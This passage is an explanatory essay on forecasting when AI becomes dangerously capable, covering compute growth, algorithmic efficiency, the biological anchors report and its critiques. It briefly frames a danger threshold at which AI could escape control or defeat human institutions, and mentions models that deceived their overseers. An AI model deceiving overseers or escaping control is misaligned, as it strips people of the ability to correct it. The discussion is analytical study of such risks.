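# When AI could become dangerously capable: how compute, efficiency and the level of intelligence required affect the date

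## What is being forecast and how it is measured

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, and they call such an estimate a timeline. Most timelines estimate when AI will be able to do the mental work that people now do for a living, because the effects on economies, science and the balance of power would probably be large from then on. Forecasters mainly measure the computing power that goes into a model, how efficiently developers use that power, and how well the model does on tests.

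Forecasting when AI could become dangerous requires two separate estimates. The first is how fast AI's abilities will grow. The second is the danger threshold, which is how capable an AI, or a large number of copies of it, would have to be to defeat human institutions or escape their control. Two people can agree on every measurement of AI progress and still give dates years apart, because one thinks only a vastly superhuman AI could defeat governments and armies, while the other thinks a large workforce of merely excellent AIs could.

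### Levels and milestones

Human-level AI does nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people do. Cognitive work is roughly anything a person can do at a desk with a computer, which includes tax law but not plumbing. Modestly superhuman AI is somewhat better than the best people at most of this work, but people can still understand or resist it in at least some fields. Superintelligence is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

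Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the GPT-4 era, argues for looking at the stage between human-level AI and superintelligence, which popular discussion tends to skip. In this stage, AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. The essay argues that people need to learn to manage such systems safely by the time this stage begins, even if far more capable AI is still a long way off. It also points out that an AI no more intelligent than its human colleagues would still have advantages over them, because it does not tire, its developers can copy it, and its copies may be able to share memories directly. Together these might make it several times as productive as a person of equal intelligence. The author expected the stage to last years, if not decades, which many forecasters would now call slow.

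"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the older term for this whole range of capabilities, but people use it to mean quite different things. Many forecasters therefore prefer narrower milestones that come with a test. The most exact come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an AI as an Automated Coder once the leading developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A company could pass this point and still keep its programmers, because people and AI together might do better than either alone.

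AI research involves writing code, but also choosing a direction, picking experiments and interpreting the results, a skill that researchers call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has both skills. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

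The broadest milestones cover cognitive work beyond AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, which puts it roughly at the boundary between the human and modestly superhuman levels. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), such a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The group defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median (the standard deviation is the usual unit of spread in a population), a superintelligence must be nine above it.

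The choice among these milestones can change a forecast even when the forecasters and the evidence are the same. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, but their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

That gap is small because the group expects automated researchers to build the broader system quickly. The gap between what AI can do and what it is used to do may be much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post of June 2026, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The post also gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap" between that point and AI doing half of those jobs will last less than ten years. Ability matters more than adoption for the danger threshold, since a model inside one company's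 data centre can be capable before it has replaced any workers, though wide use would give it more systems to reach.

Other people forecast events rather than abilities. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists several such events, including a visible takeover by AI and a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. The timing of these events depends on the danger threshold as well as the pace of progress. Some forecasts also assume that nothing holds development back. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. Such a forecast can be a good estimate under that assumption and still not come true, because a government or company may slow development.

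### Compute, efficiency and the arithmetic of doubling

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running compute, or inference compute, is the number of operations the finished model needs each time someone uses it. The developer pays for training once but keeps paying for running compute while the model is in service.

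As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text (a word or a piece of one), and running it takes about two. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The compute used in training would therefore be enough to generate 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. Real chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the true figure is lower, but a developer that can train a model can usually run a great many copies of it.

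An AI that could replace a researcher only by using every chip in the country would change little, so the AI Futures Project's definitions limit how much compute each type of AI may use. An Automated Coder may use 5% of the company's compute and a Superhuman AI Researcher 1%. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of those remote jobs at once, using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If reaching some test score took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 2 × 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A developer that also triples its training compute over that year has 3 × 4 = 12 times as much effective compute as before. Its new model should be about as good as one trained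 with last year's methods on twelve times last year's compute.

A weakness of this measure is that "a given level of ability" means a given score on some test, and a different test can yield a different gain in efficiency. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts depend heavily on effective compute, acknowledges this and adds that it is increasingly doubtful whether any single figure for training compute determines what a model can do. One reason for doubt is that a model often does better when it uses more running compute to work on a problem for longer.

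Quantities like these tend to grow exponentially, so forecasters quote a doubling time. For a falling requirement, the doubling time is how long it takes to halve. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year, so one that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, per year. Forecasters measure larger changes in orders of magnitude. Each is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

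| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 40 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| 6 months | 4 times | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 months |
| 3 months | 16 times | 10 months |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so its doubling rate is the sum of theirs. If training compute doubles every 6 months and efficiency every 12, effective compute doubles every 4 months, because 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. Over a year, training compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 2-fold, so effective compute grows 8-fold.

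The slower AI progresses, the more the dispute over the danger threshold matters to the date when AI could become dangerously capable. Suppose reaching the threshold takes ten times less effective compute than people had assumed. The date then comes 13 months sooner if effective compute doubles every 4 months, and 27 months sooner if it doubles every 8 months.

### Measures of ability

Compute is an input. To see what it buys, forecasters lean on two measures of output above all.

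The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, record how often a model succeeds at each, and fit a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Witkin describes and criticises this procedure in *Against the METR graph*. A time horizon of four hours means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours, however long the model takes. The tasks are typically self-contained and easy to check, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

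The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. Under that assumption, a steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute.

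A third quantity, uplift, is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of the people who build AI. An engineer who finishes twice as much work with AI has an uplift of 2. Doubling every researcher's output does not double the pace of research, because experiments also need compute, and the supply of compute does not double with it. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of AI progress as a whole is much more significant than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

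### Frontier AI in December 2026

The best models can now do some work at the top of the human range. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

AI is also speeding up its own development. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes the findings. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

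AI models' abilities remain uneven. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report fast gains in the skills that AI research needs and growing difficulty in measuring them. Their tests included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR employees found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolated benchmark trends would suggest. People who follow the field closely don't consider these systems human-level at everything, but quite a few no longer think it very unlikely that they soon will be.

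### Kinds of evidence

No single method answers both halves of the question. Compute-based forecasts calculate a date from an assumed compute requirement and an assumed growth rate. They show how far the date moves when an input changes, but give little reason to believe the requirement itself. Measurements of efficiency and computing power can determine the growth rates, at least for the past. Trends in test results measure ability directly, without assuming a compute requirement, but somebody still has to decide which score amounts to human-level work.

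Studies inside AI companies could show whether AI is already speeding up the development of better AI, an effect that extrapolating older trends would miss. Simulations project how that feedback would continue. They are useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, including assumptions that nobody has been able to check. Surveys record what informed people believe, and the accuracy of past forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust those beliefs.

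Estimating the danger threshold requires a different kind of evidence. Arguments about power can help identify what an AI would have to do to defeat human institutions, and where it might fail. Historical cases in which small groups beat larger powers show that numbers and resources do not always decide such contests, though the victors have all been humans, with human bodies and human allies. Experiments and incidents, which come closest to direct observation, can show that a particular model deceived its overseers or broke into a computer system under particular conditions, but that is far from showing that an AI could defeat a state that is fighting back.

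## Dates calculated from a compute requirement

The most direct way to predict when AI will reach a given level is to estimate how much effective compute that would take, compare it with what developers already have, and divide the gap by the speed at which they are closing it. The compute requirement is the hard part to estimate, because nobody has built such a system yet.

### The wait formula

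Let G be the gap in orders of magnitude, so that a capability needs 10^G times as much effective compute as today's best model. Let training compute grow by a factor of a each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of b. After t years, effective compute will have grown by a factor of (a × b)^t, and the capability comes within reach when (a × b)^t = 10^G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the wait in years:

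t = G / (log₁₀ a + log₁₀ b)

The denominator is the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year. If a = 4 and b = 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, so a gap of four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) takes 3.7 years to close.

| Yearly growth in training compute (a) | Yearly growth in efficiency (b) | Wait if G = 4 | Cost of each extra order of magnitude |
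|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 3.7 years | 11 months |
| 4 times | 6 times | 2.9 years | 9 months |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 6.1 years | 18 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 4.2 years | 13 months |

Since a and b enter the formula in the same way, doubling the growth factor for compute saves as much time as doubling the one for efficiency. The saving is larger when growth is slow. For example, raising b from 3 to 6 brings the date forward by ten months if compute is growing 4-fold a year, but by almost two years if it is growing only 1.5-fold. The formula treats the two rates as independent, which they probably aren't. Researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, so slower growth in compute would probably reduce efficiency gains as well.

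Underestimating the compute requirement by a factor of ten makes the calculated date less than a year too early when effective compute is growing fast, as the last column of the table shows. If effective compute only doubles each year, the same mistake makes the date 3.3 years too early.

Growth may also slow partway. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year for two years, and then growth in training compute drops from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year. A gap of two orders of magnitude closes just before the slowdown, a gap of four takes 4.8 years, and a gap of six takes 7.9 years. A slowdown therefore delays the estimated date more when the assumed requirement is higher.

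Nobody knows G exactly, so forecasters work with a range. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the gap is between two and six orders of magnitude. If growth is 12-fold a year, the wait is 80% likely to be between 1.9 and 5.6 years. At 4.5-fold growth, the range is 3.1 to 9.2 years. Uncertainty about growth moves the late end of the range more than the early end, because halving the orders of magnitude gained per year doubles the wait, which adds more time than doubling them would remove.

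### What a lower danger threshold does to the date

A lower danger threshold makes G smaller. If AI could defeat human institutions with D orders of magnitude less effective compute than people assumed, the date comes forward by D / (log₁₀ a + log₁₀ b) years, whatever the original G was. Suppose one person believes that only a superintelligence could do it, and another believes that a system needing a thousandth of the effective compute would be enough. Their dates differ by 2.8 years if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, by 4.6 years if it grows 4.5-fold, and by ten years if it doubles. If D is larger than the original G, AI has already passed the threshold.

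Calculating a date requires some idea of where the threshold is, as well as the rate of progress towards it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) illustrates this with a joke law, under which the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, he argues, nobody could use it to work out when the world would end, because nobody knows what the required IQ is today.

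### How much computation a brain does

For a long time the only evidence about G was the human brain, the one system known to do human-level work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated, mainly from what the retina does, that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow. As Yudkowsky notes, supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

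In Yudkowsky's essay, a series of imaginary conversations, a fictional Moravec defends the forecast by saying that even an error of three orders of magnitude would move the date by only ten years. This follows from the wait formula if computing power doubles every year and efficiency stays constant. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only errors in the number of operations, and Moravec also lacked a method for turning operations into intelligence.

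The most thorough attempt to estimate the number itself is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- Estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
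- Take a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scale up.
- Use the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle, a physical limit on how little energy it takes to erase a bit of information, to find a ceiling.
- Infer computing capacity from how much information the brain's parts can send one another, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly.

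He gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, and found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and saw an under 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. These are estimates of how much would be enough. The most efficient way to do a brain's work might not resemble a brain and might need far less.

A computer with that much power already existed. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020. But Carlsmith points out that a machine would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and above all the right software, which might be very hard to create. In modern AI, creating the software means training it, which takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network he cites took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and about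 10¹⁰ to classify a picture.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate that training cost in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where she asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years. This definition is based on the AI's effects, so it differs from human-level AI, but most people who use the report treat the two as roughly the same.

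Cotra started with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and added an order of magnitude, on the grounds that human designs in 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain. From the usual proportions of neural networks, she estimated that a model using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then calculated the training requirement as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, where a second is measured by how long a person would take. H is the "horizon length", which is roughly how many seconds the model has to act before it can get feedback on how well it did. N is the number of training examples, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

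In his critique, Yudkowsky puts N at about 10¹³ for a network of this size. A horizon of 100 seconds then gives 10¹⁶ × 10² × 10¹³ = 10³¹ FLOP, and a horizon of 10⁸ seconds (about three years) gives 10³⁷ FLOP. Cotra's central estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, and she called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A model can learn to predict the next word from very short stretches of experience, but learning to pick up an unfamiliar skill over several months might require a great many episodes that each last several months.

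She also considered quite different starting points, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Anchor | What it implies about the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain does 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and age 32; human designers might need about 1,000 times more | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time, about 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
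| Genome | A network with only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), but with horizons of years | 10% |
| Neural network, medium or long horizon | A brain-sized network with horizons from hours to years, up to about 10³⁸ FLOP | 45% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

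The evolution figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra got the second number by assuming that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. She spent little time on this anchor and thought it too pessimistic, because evolution was not optimised to use little computation.

Cotra also adjusted her estimate of the compute requirement on economic grounds. The most expensive training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about a million dollars. If that much computation, or a little more, were enough to train an AI that could transform the economy, some company would presumably have noticed. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

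That gave a distribution over G. According to a summary in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach about a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years, and she capped all three trends. From 2025 on, these rates would together multiply effective compute by about 2.4 a year, or tenfold every 2.6 years.

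*Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra's model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2031 and a nearly 80% chance by the end of the century. In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and seen the field progress faster than she expected.

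### Does biology constrain AI design?

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was worthless, however carefully Cotra had carried it out. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it.

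On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. Moravec graphed it almost perfectly and still got the date wrong, because he could not have known that AI would later depend on enormous training runs.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's allowance for better methods was inadequate. If better methods only halve the compute requirement every two or three years, he argued, then people in 2006 should have been able to match the best Go programs of a decade later with 8 to 16 times the computing power. He did not believe they could have, because they did not yet know how to train networks with many layers. He also cited Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, which Cotra's 2020 forecast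 fit with its median of about 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, answered that the report set something closer to a limit than a prediction. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the method is useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it. If a brute-force route becomes affordable by some year, he reasons, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes Cotra making the same argument in the original report, where she allows for AI built in ways that have nothing to do with current methods. As for Platt's law, his own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less.

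The bound holds only if the brute-force route works, and whether it does was the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Yudkowsky suspected that a network like GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level even if scaled up to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought that scaling up something not too different from GPT-3 probably would work. Results so far favor Karnofsky, since developers have gone far beyond GPT-3's abilities with larger networks of broadly the same family, although they have also changed how they train and use them.

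Yudkowsky was right, though, that a compute estimate based on the methods of 2020 would be too high. He argued that this error was predictable because knowledge accumulates and researchers are always looking for methods that need less compute. He expected the reduction to come from a change of paradigm, perhaps a small one within deep learning, but it came mostly from steady improvements, at a much faster rate than Cotra had allowed for.

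### Which numbers were wrong

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where he asks why a forecast that got so much right about how AI would develop was apparently about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasters' assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

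She predicted fairly accurately how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not allow for longer training runs. Her biggest mistake was about efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled every year. On the logarithmic scale that matters for the date, this mistake accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth she missed.

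Alexander describes the whole distance as about twelve orders of magnitude. With G = 12, the wait formula gives 22 years at the growth rate Cotra expected and 12 years at the rate Epoch AI measured. Correcting efficiency alone gives 13. Counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.)

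Crox's recalculation gives 2030, but it corrects a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, not Cotra's original. Davidson extended Cotra's work to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043 before anyone corrected the growth rates. The AI Futures Project likewise finds that Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The move from the 2050s to 2030 therefore combines faster measured growth with an assumed feedback effect. Alexander correctly remarks that 2030 fits current opinion, though that opinion is also a forecast.

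Cotra's estimate of efficiency gains proved wrong, and she had warned readers that efficiency was the part of the model she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks to match AlexNet, the leading one of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on something as broad as transforming the economy.

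The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but the forecast would still have been wrong without it. A 16-month halving time means that efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year, far less than tripling. Alexander explains the gap by arguing that measured progress varies by as much as a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 network had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the possible efficiency gains there, while many more remained to be found at the frontier.

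The anchors affect the forecast less than the growth rates do, though they attracted more ridicule. Alexander reports that keeping only the estimate based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. The forecast therefore depends little on the odder assumptions, such as those about nematodes. The brain-sized estimate could still be wrong, and nobody can check it until someone has trained an AI that meets the definition.

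Some critics had noticed this weakness in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, mainly the continuation of Moore's law (the long-running trend towards cheaper computing), and mentioned the thin evidence on efficiency almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for efficiency and price trends instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. Cotra gave readers tools for trying other values, but her own forecast put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

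### What a compute requirement leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of G would give only the date when developers have enough effective compute. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because developers might have the compute but lack the training data, or still have to do safety testing or satisfy regulators. In the long run she expected it to understate the chance, because people would have had time to discover an entirely different way of building AI.

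Data is a problem for newer forecasting models too. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, guesses that modelling data separately would make the dates slightly later, particularly if AI-generated text and exercises prove a poor substitute for real data.

A constant growth rate also becomes hard to defend once AI does some of the research. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in about 2004, why Moore's law should continue at the same pace once computers could think thousands of times faster than the people who had kept it going. Kurzweil replied that the faster research was what would keep it on pace. In the wait formula, feedback from AI research makes b rise over time, so the last order of magnitude takes less time than the first. Davidson's ten-year revision gives some idea of how much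 this feedback could change the date.

Cotra's single figure for training compute also left out the gains from using more compute to run a model, which became important around 2024. Alexander thinks these gains were too small, on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, to explain much of her error. They could matter much more when only two or three orders of magnitude remain. If longer thinking gave a developer the equivalent of one order of magnitude more training compute, the developer would reach its target 11 months earlier, assuming 12-fold annual growth.

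Using a single G also means assuming that abilities arrive together. If persuading officials takes ten times as much effective compute as breaking into their computers, the two abilities arrive almost a year apart if effective compute grows 12-fold annually, and more than three years apart if it only doubles. The date of a takeover would depend on which of them an AI needs, and we can't determine that with a calculation based on the human brain.

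Forecasters no longer have to start from the brain. The AI Futures Project, which thinks the brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, now estimates how much compute an Automated Coder would require by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Its forecasters still have to guess how long a time horizon such a system would need, but they can check their guesses against existing models.

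## Measured gains in the efficiency of training

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because she expected training methods to improve much more slowly than they did. Efficiency is harder to measure than compute. A company knows how many chips it has bought, but to find out how much its methods have improved, someone has to compare its new model with the one last year's methods would have produced with the same compute, and that model was probably never trained.

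Researchers can measure gains in training efficiency by retraining old and new designs side by side, as Hernandez and Brown did with image recognition. This gives clean results, but only at sizes they can afford to train. They can also collect the scores of models that other people trained over many years and use statistics to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of a later date.

### A statistical estimate for 2012 to 2023

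Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a statistical approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and found 231 with all the information they needed. They measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen.

They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

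L = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a 2020 model behaves like a 2015 model with more parameters and more data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the growth rates of the two factors.

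The researchers tried about 90 versions of this equation and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. At those rates, better methods alone would take between 15 months and four years to increase effective compute tenfold.

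The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which lowered the loss. Ho and colleagues also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text, and they left out everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

The trend implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they never observed an efficiency gain that large in their data. Nobody has measured it directly, because no one in 2014 trained a language model with the compute used in 2023. Ho and colleagues also suspected that some recent innovations would give little or no benefit in very small models.

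### Testing the innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small modern language model, replaced individual improvements with older techniques, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as a design from before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

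Gundlach and colleagues found the rest of the gain when they changed the size of the models. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. Developers then switched to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and found that the transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves gave a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

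For the compute levels of 2023, around 10²² FLOP, they calculated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting a 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data saved a further factor of 3.7. The error in that rule wasted little compute in small models and more in large ones. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the corrected rule, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

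These totals are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, had 6,930 where the revised version has 3,360. Both figures extrapolate a curve from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and few people have tried to tune a large LSTM properly. But the share that depends on scale barely changed between versions (it was 89% before), and the researchers directly measured the widening gap between the two designs.

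### Why scale dependence spoils the multiplication

Suppose that a new architecture needs a tenth as much compute as an old one for a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and that its advantage doubles whenever the run gets ten times bigger.

| Training compute with the new architecture | Advantage | Compute the old architecture would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10 times | 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 20 times | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
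| 10²² FLOP | 40 times | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10²³ FLOP | 80 times | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If a developer adopts the new architecture, then spends several years scaling up from the top row to the bottom one and changes nothing else, its effective compute grows 8,000-fold, measured against the old architecture. Training compute accounts for a factor of 1,000, so efficiency seems to have improved eightfold, even though the developer's algorithms have not changed since the first year.

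Now suppose human-level AI would take 8,000 times as much compute as the developer's latest model, using the same methods. Another 1,000-fold increase in compute would not be enough. A forecaster who extends the trend would expect it to be, because efficiency supplied the remaining factor of eight last time, but that factor existed only by comparison with an architecture that nobody uses any more.

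Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain in efficiency can depend on the model chosen for comparison. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer on ever larger computers, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

Scale dependence also matters when forecasting the effect of slower compute growth. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and 88% of the efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale) depends on the growth in compute. If compute growth drops to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth also drops to about 1.5-fold. A gap of four orders of magnitude, measured against the same older baseline, then takes 11 years to close, whereas the wait formula gives 6 years if it treats the two rates as independent.

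How far this applies to the future is uncertain, because the 88% comes from just two historical changes. The research organisation Forethought, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, considers them only weak evidence that forecasters can't infer future algorithmic progress from the past. But smaller experiments could also delay discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that helps mostly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with little compute might discard it.

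### How much comes from better data

Ho and colleagues left open how much of the gain came from better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss, because it depends on how closely the test text resembles the training text.

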